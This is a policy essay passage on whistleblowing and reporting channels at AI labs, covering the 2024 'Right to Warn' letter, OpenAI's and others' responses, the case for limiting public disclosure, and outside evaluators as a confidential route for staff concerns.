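The 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* proposed an anonymous process for raising concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Its signatories accepted that staff should use this process first once it existed, but wanted them to remain free to warn the public until then. They also said companies should not punish staff for sharing confidential information about risks if other routes had failed.

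OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate, and pointed to its Integrity Line and its Safety and Security Committee. Daniel Ziegler, a former employee who had helped organise the letter, answered that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its commitments. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped most non-disparagement terms, and both let staff report anonymously. But reports to OpenAI's Integrity Line go to its own compliance team, and the company's policy gives staff outside Europe no right to warn the public. Neel Nanda, who signed the letter, still leads a team at Google DeepMind, according to AIWI.

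Companies have a serious argument for limiting public disclosure. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and cites its technology's importance to US national security. Executives also worry that staff could release any secret they liked and call it whistleblowing. Disclosure could also help criminals. If the engineer published how she got the model to attack networks, for example, they could use her method to do the same.

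This argument is much weaker against confidential reports to people who can keep a secret. US law gives some immunity to anyone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. AIWI runs a service that lets insiders ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. According to Transformer, whose reporter has worked extensively with whistleblowers, almost all of them try an official channel before approaching the press. A lab that fears leaks therefore has its own reason to give staff a competent outsider to talk to.

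### Outside evaluators as a route for concerns

In September 2026, Altman promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what OpenAI's staff have. An evaluator with that access could understand the engineer's result, keep it confidential and perhaps rerun her test before Thursday. A regulator or journalist could rarely act that fast.

OpenAI's earlier arrangements suggest possible limits to this route. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that outside testing of its GPT-5.5 model finished only after broad internal use had begun. Evaluators needed the company's approval to publish their findings before release, and OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its own report. METR published findings after such a review and wrote that the company's changes had not affected its conclusions. Google DeepMind also decides what its reports include from outside tests.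 It pays evaluators but says payment does not depend on their conclusions.

Even an honest evaluator has a reason to avoid conflict with a lab that can refuse access next time. An engineer who talks to an evaluator also takes a risk. Korbak says that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for dismissing him. For evaluators to be a safe route, the lab would need to put in writing what staff may tell them and let evaluators keep a source's name from managers. Evaluators would also need the right to take an unresolved concern to the board without an executive's permission, and the board should have to approve any decision to end their access early.
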